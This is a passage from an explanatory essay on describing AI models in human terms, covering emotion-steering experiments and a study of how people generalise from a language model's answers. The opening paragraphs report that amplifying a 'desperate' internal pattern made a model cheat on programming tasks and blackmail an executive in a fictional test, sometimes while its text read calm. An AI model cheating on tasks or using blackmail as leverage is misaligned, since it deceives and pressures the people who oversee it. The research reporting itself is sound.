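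The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns while the model worked. Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. It also made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail an executive in a fictional scenario. Without intervention, that version did so 22% of the time. Strengthening "calm" reduced both behaviours. The scenario was contrived in the way Summerfield and colleagues criticise, but these experiments did include a comparison with the unaltered model. They give "desperate" a specific meaning that helps predict cheating and blackmail.

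Anthropic states that none of this shows whether the model feels anything, and warns against taking its expressions of emotion at face value. It also claims that anthropomorphic reasoning is "essential" for understanding such models. That may be true for researchers who can measure the patterns, but nobody tested whether it helps ordinary users, who see only the text. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern sometimes increased cheating while the text still read as calm and methodical, so a user would not have known to call the model desperate. The patterns also mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the passage being written, so someone who expected a desperate model to stay desperate, as a person might, would often be wrong.

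### Generalising from one answer to another

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, proposes that people ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it is one. That depends on how far predictions extend beyond the behaviour people have already seen. A person who "understands calculus" can solve many kinds of problem, but an AI model may solve some of them and fail at others that seem easier.

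Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise in this way. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one.

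People sometimes generalised in ways that would be reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. Those who saw Llama-2 70B correctly answer a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged a simple moral scenario.

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can do worse in practice when users overestimate what it can do. Imagine that one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model ten arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics in general and gives it ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets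 only 20 of the 30 right, although it can do everything the first model can.

To see whether this happened with real models, they trained a small language model on the survey to estimate people's beliefs, and compared these with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the estimated belief that an answer will be right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Score = average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α(1 − y)]

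A higher α puts more weight on wrong answers. When α is 1, the score suits someone who would use the model if it seemed at least 50% likely to be right. When α is 99, it suits someone who would need to be 99% sure. These are the scores for four of the models:

| | 50% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

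GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first by the 50% standard and last by the 99% standard. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident when mistakes are serious. But GPT-4 came last by a tiny margin. The 99% standard puts nearly all the weight on wrong answers, so the scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with roughly 61% for Alpaca. The estimates also come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The average may hide larger errors on closely related questions, since most random pairs do not affect people's beliefs.

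All these models are now obsolete, and people may generalise differently after more experience with AI. The study also did not vary how the model was described, so it cannot show whether words like "understands" make people generalise too far. The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion suggest that such words might, because people who read that it had feelings also assumed it was more autonomous.

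An experiment could test this by introducing one agent, R5, to three groups. The first group would read that R5 is looking for people, the second would read that it signals when it detects warmth near an obstacle, and the third would only see examples of its behaviour. Everyone would then predict what R5 does when it meets a person, a dog, or someone in a thick coat that hides their body heat. The first group should predict well for the person. If they did worse than the other groups on the dog and the coat, the phrase "looking for people" would have led them to expect an ability that R5 does not have.
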